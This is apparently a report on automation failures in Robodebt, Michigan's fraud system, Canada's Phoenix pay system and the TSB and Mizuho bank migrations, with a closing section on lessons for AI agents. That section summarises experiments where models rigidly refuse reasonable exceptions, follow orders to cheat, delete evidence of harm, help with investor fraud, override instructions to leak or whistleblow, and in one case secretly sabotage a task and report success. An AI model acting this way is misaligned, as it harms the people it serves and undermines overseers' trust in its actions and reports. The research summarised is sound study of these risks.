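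Claimants who contested the findings helped expose the problem. Their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. In August 2015 the agency ended automatic findings of fraud and returned the decision to trained staff, who had to contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The state legislature later wrote the changes into law. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

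### Phoenix: fewer people and unfinished software

Canada's government pays about 290,000 employees under more than 80,000 pay rules, many of them from union agreements. For decades each department had its own pay advisors. When an employee was promoted, went on leave or worked overtime, an advisor entered the change into a 40-year-old computer system and did by hand many of the steps that the system could not. The advisors also answered employees' questions and corrected errors.

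The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) explains that the government replaced about 1,200 pay-advisor positions in 46 departments and agencies with 550 positions, 460 of them for advisors, at a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Many of the old advisors did not move there, so their replacements were new to the job. The government then introduced Phoenix, a commercial payroll program it had adapted with IBM's help.

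Under the new process, the employee's department entered a change in its own personnel system, and an advisor in Miramichi added the remaining details to Phoenix. Phoenix calculated the pay, and the department was supposed to review the amount before authorizing payment. People still entered the data and reviewed the pay, but the advisor no longer worked alongside the employee. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) found that departments often learned only at the last minute when they could use Phoenix, so staff had to check payments in the evening or on weekends, and sometimes could not check them at all.

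Managers knew before the launch that the staffing plan was failing. Under the old arrangement, each advisor had handled an average of 184 employees' files. The plan assumed 200 after the move to Miramichi and 400 once Phoenix was running, but by July 2015 the advisors there could handle only about 150 each. The center still received twice as many files when Phoenix started.

The software, like the staff, was not ready. IBM had estimated that building and introducing it would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or deferred more than 100 functions, including processing retroactive pay, rather than ask for more money. Auditors later examined 111 of the functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch. They found that 30 were missing and that about a fifth of the rest had failed testing and had not been retested.

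In June 2015 the executives canceled a pilot in one department because of serious defects. They could not reschedule it without delaying the launch, so they launched without a pilot. In February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner advised starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider this advice before the launch on February 24. They had finished a contingency plan less than two weeks earlier, and all but one of its scenarios assumed that Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem. The department in charge argued that delay was dangerous too, partly because it lacked the money and, after the job cuts, the pay advisors to keep the old system going.

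The auditors checked a sample of employees and found pay errors (underpayments, overpayments or delays) for about 30% of them on one payday in April 2016 and 51% on a payday a year later. Over the whole fiscal year, 62% received incorrect pay at least once. Departments reported in June 2017 that the government owed C$228 million to 51,000 employees, while 59,000 others owed it C$295 million.

The backlog of pay requests helps to separate the effect of losing experienced advisors from the effect of the software. It more than doubled during 2015, from about 42,000 to 96,000, before Phoenix had processed any payments. Some of that growth came from departments still transferring their files to Miramichi, but the auditors also blamed the advisors' low output on a lack of training and experience. After the launch, the backlog grew to 494,500 by June 2017. Pay errors also increased in departments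 that had kept their own advisors, so inexperience in Miramichi cannot explain all of the increase.

Employees could see mistakes in their own pay, yet the department in charge took four months to recognize that it had a serious problem. It first blamed much of the trouble on users who did not understand the system. It later restored some of the capacity it had cut by opening temporary pay offices, hiring more advisors and training staff in other departments to help. Statistics Canada avoided part of the trouble by keeping its old system for temporary census workers. The government now plans to move to a different system, Dayforce, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*.

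### Which harms came from lost checks?

The strongest evidence that unwritten knowledge mattered comes from Canada. The team building Phoenix did not draw on other departments' long experience with complicated pay, or even show those departments a complete list of what the system would do. Pay advisors who had spent years on the shift rules for nurses or coast guard crews could have pointed out what was missing. Keeping more of these advisors, or carefully recording their work, might have prevented some errors.

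In Australia, the most important check was already in the department's written guidelines, which made averaging a last resort. The officials who proposed the scheme knew this. A June 2014 planning document quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission acknowledged the policy and discussed how to change it. Officers also provided a smaller, unwritten check, because in a conversation they could notice that someone had misunderstood the question. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programs and give them a way to report problems openly.

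Michigan falls somewhere in between. An experienced investigator may well have sensed which mismatches were innocent, but asking claimants for their side before declaring them guilty of fraud is too basic to count as tacit knowledge.

Other harms came from defects that managers knew about. The Phoenix executives had lists of failed tests, and 14 departments and agencies had raised significant concerns. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* reports that Robodebt went into full operation with unsolved technical problems. The software sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. More documentation would have helped little where managers had already been warned and went ahead anyway.

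A complete description of the staff's work would have done even less about the pressure to save money. Meers and colleagues called the decision not to collect payroll records "fundamental to the efficiency and scale" of the Australian system. Officers had spent much of their time obtaining those records, so the government could not keep this check for every case and still save as much as it expected. In Canada, most of the projected savings of C$70 million a year depended on employing fewer pay advisors. A description that showed managers what they would lose by cutting this work would also have shown them where they could save money.

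The old processes had faults. Australia's officers examined only about one discrepancy in fifteen, so they probably missed many genuine overpayments, and Canada's 40-year-old payroll system would eventually have needed replacing. But automation did not have to remove the checks. Software could have drafted the letters to Australian employers and entered their answers, leaving officers to handle any cases that were still unclear. This would have saved less money, but the debts would have been based on what people actually earned.

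A written warning also doesn't help if it never reaches the person who can act on it. The Australian Cabinet approved a proposal that did not mention averaging. In Canada, the deputy minister responsible for Phoenix heard about the project only from the three executives running it. Six days before the launch, they told him everything was ready.

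## What do bank core-system replacements show about changing over?

Canada's executives launched the Phoenix payroll system without a pilot and without running the old system beside it. Banks must also decide whether to take these precautions when they replace the software that keeps their accounts. The British bank TSB's replacement failed in 2018, which led to investigations by two regulators and a 262-page independent review, so outsiders can follow the decisions behind the failure in unusual detail.

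This software, the core banking system, holds the record of every account, including what the bank owes customers and what they owe it. It adds wages, deducts payments, calculates interest and charges fees. Phone apps, cash machines and branch clerks all look up balances in it. To replace the system, a bank has to copy these records without losing anything, and the new system has to answer millions of requests from the first morning. TSB copied its records successfully, but its new system couldn't handle the requests.

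### Why TSB moved its customers in one weekend

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems. TSB later told Parliament that this left a competitor in control of the cost and timing of every change. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015. It expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB to its own platform, Proteo, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks.

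Sabadell's technology subsidiary, Sabis, had to build a British version of Proteo with 221 applications, only 69 of which already existed. TSB also had to describe how it worked in about 150 documents called dossiers. Staff were unsure how much detail to include, and the work ran months late. In March 2016 TSB's board went ahead with a timetable while the dossiers were still incomplete, so nobody yet knew everything the new system had to do. The regulators attributed the later outage mostly to configuration, capacity and coding, which suggests that the dossiers were not the main cause.

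The managers had built the timetable backwards from a target of late 2017, but by September 2017 they knew they would miss it. Nine days after deciding to make a new plan, and almost a month before the board approved one, TSB announced that it would move to the new system in the first quarter of 2018. Outside consultants had calculated that, at the current pace, even a reduced set of about 39,000 user tests would take until the end of February. The new plan allowed until the end of December for most of a slightly larger set of tests.

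The plan came with 15 principles for keeping the project safe, and by April TSB had departed from three of them. It overlapped testing stages that should have run one after another. Staff began rehearsing the move before they had completed a clean trial transfer of the data. TSB also dropped the separate phase of regression testing, in which testers repeat earlier tests to check whether later changes have broken anything. In June 2018 Andrew Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority, told the Treasury Committee's *Service Disruption at TSB* (2018) hearing that some of TSB's repairs were causing faults elsewhere, which suggested to him that this testing had been weak.

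TSB had several reasons for moving its customers' accounts in a single event. A staged move between two companies' systems would have been difficult and expensive, and TSB believed Lloyds would resist it. If the bank had moved one product at a time, a customer with a mortgage and a current account would also have stopped seeing both in one place. But Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to review the project, found that the board never discussed the choice in any depth. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* quotes the firm's view that a single event is "the fastest, cheapest and least complex way to proceed", if the bank understands the risks and tests the platform thoroughly.

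Rollback was practically impossible. TSB had to give Lloyds formal notice that it was leaving, which it did ten days before the launch, and Lloyds' platform would shut down soon after the data moved. The board had recognized the danger in December 2015, recording in its minutes that the bank must not end up "without an IT infrastructure."

### The test on one data centre

TSB's new platform ran in two data centres at once. A load balancer sent each customer to one of them, and if one failed, the other could take over all the work. TSB planned to test both together under load from many simulated customers.

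On 28 February 2018 the committee in charge of testing considered and rejected using only one data centre. Sabis then proposed it again, and TSB accepted outside the committee, without recording the decision or reporting it upwards. TSB had already moved its cash machines and some other services to the new platform, and the full test would have shut the cash machines down for three or four hours. The contract had required a separate copy of the system for testing, but none was available.

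The staff who agreed to test in only one data centre had a plausible argument that if one centre could handle the load, two could handle it easily. But this depended on the two centres being identical and working together properly, and they weren't. After the launch, a customer might log in at one centre and have the next request sent to the other, which had no record of the login, so the customer would see a message that the session had expired. A test in one centre could not reveal this problem, however many customers it simulated, because there was no second centre for requests to reach.

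The Prudential Regulation Authority says only that TSB missed an opportunity to find some of the faults, but the Financial Conduct Authority says in its *Final Notice* (2022) that the full test would probably have found the problem.

The final test report did mention the single data centre, but as a reason for confidence. It said testers had used half the capacity, so the live system should perform better. The two-page summary, which executives received at 5:19 p.m. the day before the board met, did not point out the omission. Paul Pester, then TSB's chief executive, said the decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board", according to the Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019).

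### How the board came to believe the bank was ready

On 18 April the directors considered a 972-page memo recommending that they proceed. Its assurance that Sabis could run the new platform consisted of one paragraph from TSB's IT department.

That paragraph relied on a letter Sabis had written on 5 April, which relied on statements from the most important of its 85 suppliers. Sabis had asked four of them for confirmation the day before, and three had replied by the time it wrote. Three of the four confirmations it eventually received listed unfinished tests or tasks. The Prudential Regulation Authority described the confirmations as partly "statements of good intention or expectations", and TSB did not ask for an updated version before the board's decision.

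Two of the bank's internal checks had also weakened. Executives asked the risk department to finish its review of the project on 8 April, two weeks before the launch, so that it would not distract staff from preparing. In February, internal auditors had closed a demand for documents about the new system's design, although senior IT staff thought they still lacked documents they needed. "I'll stay quiet with audit", one of them wrote, while urging colleagues to keep pressing for the information. Written controls can thus depend on people being willing to report that they are not working.

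TSB (2019) replied to the Slaughter and May review that the board had acted on a large body of evidence, including nine successful rehearsals and early moves and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But the pilot involved only about one person for every 3,000 customers, and the directors could not question a testing decision that nobody had told them about. The law firm still thought they should have asked more questions. Williams (2019) reports that the firm concluded the board lacked "common sense" and the head of IT had made an "ill-judged" assessment of the bank's readiness.

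### What happened to customers

The new system opened to customers on the evening of Sunday 22 April. According to Bailey, TSB identified the first problems at 6:20 p.m., about 20 minutes after the switch. Customers soon reported seeing other people's finances, usually those of relatives, and the bank shut its online services at 7 p.m. to find out why. This fault affected 440 customers.

On Monday customers tried to log in about 900,000 times. Only around 10% of attempts succeeded on internet banking, compared with between 65% and 80% on the mobile app, where 48% of attempted payments failed. Customers who could not get online telephoned, but a configuration fault had left the bank with only about a quarter of its planned telephone lines. Those who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Many customers went to a branch, where card readers and cash-handling machines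 were also failing. Staff and branches were the backup for the website, but they depended on the same new platform.

Up to 1.9 million people were locked out of their TSB accounts, according to The Herald's *MPs advise TSB board consider sacking chief executive*. Online services improved considerably within a week, but TSB did not return to normal until 10 December 2018.

Fraud became a serious problem about two weeks after the launch. Computer Weekly reports that Slaughter and May found attacks reached 70 times their usual level. By early June there had been about 10,600 incidents, and French (2018) reported in *1,300 TSB customers have lost money to fraudsters, MPs told* that thieves had taken money from 1,300 customers. TSB said that its fraud defences had not failed and that criminals were exploiting the confusion. That may be true of the software, but a telephone line for reporting theft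 is also a safeguard. At times TSB answered only one in ten calls to its fraud team, and some customers waited nine hours.

TSB (2019) put the cost of the aftermath in 2018 at £330.2 million.

| Cost | £ million |
|---|---|
| Compensation, and the staff to handle it | 125.2 |
| Extra staff and advisers to repair systems | 122.4 |
| Fraud and operational losses | 49.1 |
| Lost income, mainly fees that TSB waived | 33.5 |

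The bank expected to recover £153 million of this from Sabis. About 80,000 customers switched their accounts elsewhere that year, up from 50,000 in 2017.

In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £18.9 million. Both amounts include a 30% reduction because TSB settled. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) also fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. The Bank of England said he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready, or considered whether to investigate further before reassuring the board.

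### Phased at the edges

TSB moved its app, cash machines, card payments and mortgage sales before April, but it moved the accounts of about five million customers, and most of the systems that served them, in one weekend. It rejects the description "big bang." In January 2019 it told Parliament it had completed "a phased migration", and it said much the same in its reply to Slaughter and May. The Prudential Regulation Authority calls the project a "predominantly single event data migration, phased by functionality." Both descriptions are accurate, because they refer to different parts of the project.

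A phased cutover limits harm when each phase puts a portion of the work through the entire new process. TSB moved its cash machines first, which showed only that the cash machines worked. It could instead have moved 50,000 customers with all their accounts, monitored their banking for a month and then moved more. Joint accounts and payments between the two systems would have complicated this, and Lloyds might have refused, but a failure would have affected only those 50,000 people.

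The early moves may even have made the main one more dangerous. TSB tested only one data centre in order to protect services that were already live. It also cited those services' performance as evidence that the platform was sound, although several had suffered outages and recovered slowly. A phase is useful only if its results can stop the next one, but managers treated these failures as early problems that would be over by April.

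TSB and its reviewers also disagreed about how many faults remained at the launch. Tech Monitor's *TSB's Slaughter and May Report* says that the law firm Slaughter and May counted 4,424 open defects, including missing functions as well as faulty ones. TSB counted 4,396 but considered only 98 of them relevant to the migration. Slaughter and May replied that TSB had wrongly excluded several major categories to reach the lower figure.

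Published summaries don't give enough detail to settle which exclusions were reasonable. Not all 4,400 defects threatened customers, but 12 days before the launch 840 of the open defects were in the two most serious classes, so 98 looks low. The board could not have learned about the mismatch between the data centres from either total, because nobody had found it yet. A list of known defects shows how much repair work remains but not how many defects testing has missed, and TSB had cut its testing short.

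### Mizuho: trouble after a staged move

Moving to a new core system in stages is not enough to prevent failures. Mizuho, Japan's third-largest bank, moved in stages to a system called MINORI in 2018 and 2019, after large breakdowns of its older systems in 2002 and 2011. The overhaul cost more than $3.6 billion. In February and March 2021, the bank had four failures in two weeks.

In the first, on 28 February, cash machines kept customers' cards and passbooks. Mizuho Bank (2021) reported that many people waited at the machines for a long time with no information. After staff emptied a machine, it looked normal, so other customers used it and lost their cards too. The bank returned only 1,244 cards and passbooks that day and did not finish until 22 April. On 3 March a network card failed, and cash machines kept another 29 cards and passbooks in the three minutes before a backup took over.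 On 7 March the bank released a program for collecting overdue interest on loans. Its designers had left out a necessary step, and some deposits failed for more than seven hours.

An independent committee found that Mizuho had moved its technical staff between jobs too often for them to build up knowledge, and that managers were reluctant to speak up (Umekawa, 2021, *Mizuho's system failures caused by corporate culture, third-party probe says*). In November, Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (2021), found that the bank had not set up a maintenance structure that could keep MINORI stable, had left known problems uncorrected, and had supervised its contractors poorly. The agency also criticized how new software was checked, which fits the failure of 7 March.

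So a lack of maintenance knowledge contributed, but there is weaker evidence that the bank lost this knowledge in the changeover. The committee described staff who never stayed long enough to acquire it, which could have happened with any system. Moving in stages helps a bank find faults that are present when each portion moves. It protects much less against a mistake in an update more than a year later, when the project team may have dispersed and its successors have to understand a system they did not build.

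### Replacements that went better

Successful replacements seldom lead to public inquiries, so much less is known about them. The best comparison with TSB is the earlier migrations by its parent, Sabadell, which had moved seven other banks to Proteo before it bought TSB. Sabadell's standard method was to transfer all the data in one weekend. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats this record as real experience but does not assess how smoothly each move went for customers.

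The same parent company used much the same method at TSB, so the single-weekend changeover alone cannot explain the different result. Papers for TSB's board in 2015 identified what had changed. Earlier bank migrations, including Sabadell's, had either moved data to a platform already in operation or built a platform without materially changing what it did. TSB was building a heavily altered platform in new data centres and moving a whole bank to it in the same program. Sabadell's Spanish acquisitions joined a system that other customers already used every day, while TSB's customers were the first to use theirs at full scale.

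IBM, which TSB called in to help with repairs, described a more cautious approach at another, unnamed financial institution. The teams ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed what had gone wrong. They then opened the new platform to people working on the project, other staff and selected groups of customers, followed by new customers and finally existing ones. At TSB, IBM had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for deciding whether to launch. TSB responded that these were "very early hypotheses" after three days' work, according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*. IBM also had an interest in presenting its own methods well, but the regulators' later findings about testing are consistent with its criticism.

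The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a better-known example of gradual replacement. Starting in 2008, it moved its products to a new core system in groups over several years, so most accounts moved to a system that was already handling others.

These cases support phased cutover, but mainly as a way to prove a new system before most customers depend on it. A bank that is building a new system and cannot return to its old one has a much stronger reason to move customers in groups than a bank joining a proven platform, which may be able to move everyone in one weekend.

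### What carries over to AI agents

Banks check a migration by reconciliation, which means comparing the records in two systems and explaining every difference. If an account held £812.40 in the old system at transfer, it must hold £812.40 in the new one. Comparing only the totals is not enough, because an error of £50 in one customer's favor can cancel out an error of £50 against another. TSB reported that it had transferred every account "to the penny", and both regulators agree that the data was transferred successfully, but customers still could not pay their bills.

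An organization that hands work to AI agents can reconcile some of it in the same way. In the invented pension office, every request should end in a changed account, a refusal or an escalation, unless it is still waiting. Every changed account should match one request, and the next payment should go to the account named in that request. Software could run these checks every night to find lost requests, duplicates and payments to the wrong place. But the checks would miss the fraud that the clerk's telephone call used to stop, because the thief's request and the changed account would match.

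Reconciliation works because both sides accept the old system's balance as what the bank owes, unless somebody proves a mistake. A clerk's decision that a request looks suspicious can't be treated as the right answer in the same way. Another experienced clerk might have approved the request, and the agent might be right to disagree with both. Sometimes nobody can find out who was right, because the office refused the request and never learned whether it was genuine.

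Bad judgments also take longer to discover. TSB's customers knew immediately that they could not log in, and the bank knew within 20 minutes. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an agent may assume the rules require it and not complain. An office that waits a week for complaints before moving the next portion of cases could therefore learn almost nothing about faulty judgment, though the same wait would have revealed a great deal about a faulty core system.

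The lessons about testing and assurance apply more directly. An office can give an agent a small share of complete cases, from the first letter to the payment, instead of the easy steps of every case. It can test at the volume it expects in live use, with the same connections to other systems, and ask suppliers what they have finished instead of whether they feel confident. It can also keep the old process available until the new one has handled enough difficult cases.

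## What is different when the replacement is an AI agent?

The systems that sent out false debts in Australia and Michigan could not understand a claimant's explanation. An AI agent can read a letter, notice that it doesn't match the file and write back with a question. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) points out that earlier automation moved discretion from frontline staff to the people who designed the system, while AI agents exercise discretion themselves. The agents do so without a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge.

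| | Fixed-rule software | Clerk | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case no rule foresaw | Applies a rule anyway, or stops | Uses her judgment | Can reason about the case, but often sticks to the written rule |
| A missing fact | Rejects the form or fills the gap with a formula | Asks, if she has time | Can ask, if the office gives it a way to |
| Escalation | Escalates when a programmed condition applies | Escalates when she is uneasy | Escalates at a point that differs from model to model |
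| An improper order | Carries out whatever the program contains | May refuse, at some risk to her job | May refuse, depending on the model and how obvious the wrong is |
| Thousands of similar cases | Gives the same answer to the same input | Varies, as do her colleagues | Can change its answer with wording, pressure or earlier cases |

Most of the evidence about agents comes from experiments in simulated offices, and the results differ greatly between models.

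### Cases that no rule foresaw

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 Americans and 13 language models the same ten dilemmas, each with six degrees of severity. The models included GPT-4o, o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2024 or 2025. In one dilemma, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, but the customer's shirt arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) would have accepted the return, while the models usually refused. In another, a family's income was one dollar over the limit for welfare benefits. Most people (79.1%) approved the benefits, and the models again tended to refuse. People became stricter as the breach grew, but the models were often just as strict about a trivial breach as a large one.

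In a benefit office, the models might have been right to enforce the income limit, because such a limit is usually law and a clerk who ignores it exceeds her authority. The people in the study were online participants, and trained caseworkers might have been stricter. The experiment also allowed only yes-or-no answers, although a sensible clerk might first check the income figure or ask a supervisor.

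Training made the models more flexible. GPT-4o's refusal rates initially differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Training on people's yes-or-no answers reduced the gap to 29.3 points, and training on 50 of their written explanations reduced it to 15.9. Some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar dilemmas. An office could therefore teach an agent part of a clerk's judgment by training it on her explanations of her decisions, but the agent would miss whatever she can't put into words and might copy her prejudices.

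### Missing facts and unfinished work

When Robodebt lacked a claimant's fortnightly earnings, it estimated them by averaging. An AI agent could ask for the payslips instead, but only if it notices that the earnings are missing and has somebody to ask.

Kozachek and Srivastava built four simulated workplaces for a city budget, hospital wards, a college course catalog and water quality. Each was a folder of records containing unfinished business, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. They tested ten models, mostly small or older, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In three quarters of the 2,400 runs, the agent received only a vague prompt such as "Do what you want." It read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a document or set itself a task in only 18.7%. In the other runs, the agent was asked for a short summary of the files. It produced something 86% of the time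 but read the main records only half the time.

The agents' idleness when told to do whatever they wanted is not very worrying, because no manager would give a new clerk that instruction. A further 600 runs used the more natural instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models worked on the unfinished business in only 3.1% of their runs. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 87%, but it also created the most work for anyone checking its figures, because in 35% of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

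The design of the experiment explains some of the inactivity. In 32.4% of the runs with vague prompts, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to send a message, so the run counted as inactivity. A clerk who needed an instruction would ask a colleague. An office that gives an agent no way to ask could wrongly conclude that the agent is idle when it needs an instruction.

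The researchers' university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because none of the files the model wrote contradicted the records. That seems reasonable for an adviser, but in a benefit office, an applicant whose claim the agent leaves unprocessed may suffer as much as one whose claim it wrongly refuses.

### When to hand a case to a person

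An agent should escalate some cases to a person, because escalating every case saves no work and escalating none lets all its mistakes through. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule for choosing between acting and escalating that minimizes the average cost. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is right, *W* the cost of a wrong decision and *L* the cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average and escalating costs *L*, so the agent should escalate whenever *p* is below 1 − *L*/*W*.

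Suppose a phone call costs the pension office $2 in staff time and a stolen pension costs $4,000. The threshold is then 99.95%. If one in 200 requests like the old man's typed email is a fraud, an agent that approves them all will be right 99.5% of the time, but the average loss will be $20 per request, ten times the cost of a call.

DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight models using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film ratings. The prompt described a simple prediction rule and how often the rule had been right in similar cases. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

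| Family | Thresholds of the two models |
|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B, 56%; Qwen3.5-397B, 81% |
| GPT | GPT-5-mini, 53%; GPT-5-nano, 91% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick, 92%; Llama 3.3 70B, over 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B, 85%; Mixtral 8x7B, over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that the model tended to escalate no matter how reliable the prediction was. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold, so an office that replaces one model with another from the same maker could receive far more or far fewer escalations, even if its instructions stay the same.

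The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly, overestimating it in 66% of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on comments, although its average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%.

These faults can be partly corrected. The researchers told the models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, and let them reason at greater length. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 62.0% to 78.8%. After further training, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of data it had not trained on. However, the training taught it to find the stated accuracy in the prompt and calculate the penalties. Without that figure, which would not be available for a new kind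 of fraud, the model invented one, and its score fell to about 84%.

### Refusing a dishonest instruction

People can refuse an improper order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do. In the main experiment, participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report a series of die rolls, and higher reports earned the participants more money. Other people and four models then acted as the agents. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Across this experiment and a similar one about tax, people complied with only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, even though refusing cost them money.

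Reminding the models about fairness did little except with GPT-4. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instruction worked best. An office that relied on this method would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty.

How people gave instructions also mattered. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they had to write exact rules for a machine. Only about 15% were honest when they could turn a dial from accuracy toward profit and leave the method to the machine. Fixed-rule software therefore has a modest safeguard, because someone has to write the dishonest rule down, though this didn't stop officials from writing averaging into the Robodebt program. With an agent, a manager doesn't have to write such a rule and can just ask it to "recover as much as possible."

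The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results for newer ones are mixed. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) tested 16 models as monitors of staff messages at an invented bank. In the test, an employee who has found evidence of fraud goes to meet the chief executive in the basement, then writes that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the agent to delete the employee's messages. Twelve models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, deleted them in at least half of their ten runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did.

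Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gone along with nearly all the cheating on die rolls, but it refused every time when the scenario involved a bleeding man. The obvious explanation is that a bleeding man is easier to recognize as a reason to refuse than a false number, and most office fraud is more like reporting a false number.

In a test described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a newer model, GPT-5.5, helped with this kind of fraud. It was working on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. The agent told 11 investors that they would share $180,000, although the company's lawyer had not approved the figure. It then drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out a $35,000 payment to Marcus, and it removed the payment from a file when he asked. It refused only when he wanted to rewrite the board's minutes. In another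 run, it refused to send the first notice to investors. The researchers were searching for failures, so the case shows that a recent model can help with fraud one clerical task at a time, but not how often it would.

### Why refusing and reporting are separate safeguards

The four models that refused to delete the bank's messages differed in how often they then tried to get help for the injured man. GPT-5.2 tried in all ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in three, o3 in two and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. Refusing kept each agent from destroying evidence, but the chief executive could still have deleted the messages himself, and a report would have given someone else the chance to stop him.

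Reporting refusals matters more with agents than with clerks because a manager can ask an agent again with almost no effort. If an agent refuses an improper order 99% of the time, a manager who gives the order to 70 fresh copies has about an even chance that at least one will obey. If each copy also had a 53% chance of reporting the order, the chance of at least one report would reach 98% by the fifth attempt. These figures assume that the copies act independently, which may not be true, but they show that a high refusal rate gives an office little protection if nobody hears about the refusals.

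The 53% comes from *Avalon-M1* (2026), in which Zarov, Course and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model, well below the frontier, to work in teams. In one simulation, agents played engineers under pressure to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every stage of training tested. Over the course of training, the share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to between 36% and 38%, climbed back to 68% and ended at 53%. The difference between the first and last figures was not statistically significant, so the simulation doesn't show a lasting decline in reporting, but it does show that reporting can change a great deal while refusal hardly changes.

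In two other simulations, reporting fell and did not recover. In one, other agents urged the model's agents to join a cyberattack. None of the model's agents joined at any stage, but the share of runs in which one of them alerted the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they have not tested that explanation.

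More reporting is not always better. In one run of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sent information from Marcus's files to the lawyer and later warned investors, after Marcus had told it to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes another simulation from the same research, in which Claude coached an employee on whistleblowing after a simulated chief executive rejected its concerns about an apparent cover-up. Lynch told the Bureau that this was "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical. According to *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs*, open-source models overrode their instructions in up to 47.7% of cases across 128 scenarios set in regulated industries. Some blew the whistle, while others tampered with evidence.

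Secret resistance is worse still, because the office believes that the work is done. Lynch and colleagues also gave models a research project that the agent had objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and in one case it disabled the experiment and then reported success. Johnnie Walters at least told the Treasury secretary when he put Nixon's list in a safe.

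*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, calls for Claude to refuse openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation" (quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Open refusal protects the person giving the order from deception, but it doesn't inform anyone else. An office that wants such orders reported needs to name someone outside the chain of command to receive the reports, and specify what the agent may disclose.

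People can also do the reporting. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) repeated the die-roll experiment with a charity bearing the losses. They let 300 observers pay to flag dishonest instructions, and flagging an instruction gave the dishonest gain to the charity. The observers flagged enough instructions to cancel out the extra harm from using AI, which they could do only because they saw the instructions. In many offices, only the manager and the agent would see them.

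### The same answer ten thousand times

Two clerks may decide the same case differently. Replacing them with an AI agent reduces this inconsistency less than people often expect, because the agent's answer can depend on details that should not matter. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models chose suppliers for an invented company. A state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

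When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five of the ten still complied every time, but compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4. These models seem to have begun treating a legal duty as a price. Pressure from managers and employees also led to many violations.

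Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. One version of the prompt said that certified suppliers were not mandatory, so these averages probably overstate how often the models broke the law.

If an office uses one model for everything, a phrase that works on it once may work in every case. A clerk can also give in to a manager, but her colleagues may not.

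*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested open models that guarded restricted information. A history of entirely correct decisions could make a model more likely to release something it should have withheld, for example after it had handled a similar-looking item. An auditor who reviewed that history would find no mistakes. Testing an agent on one case at a time would also miss the problem, which depends on the order in which cases arrive.

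### Where agents could add safeguards

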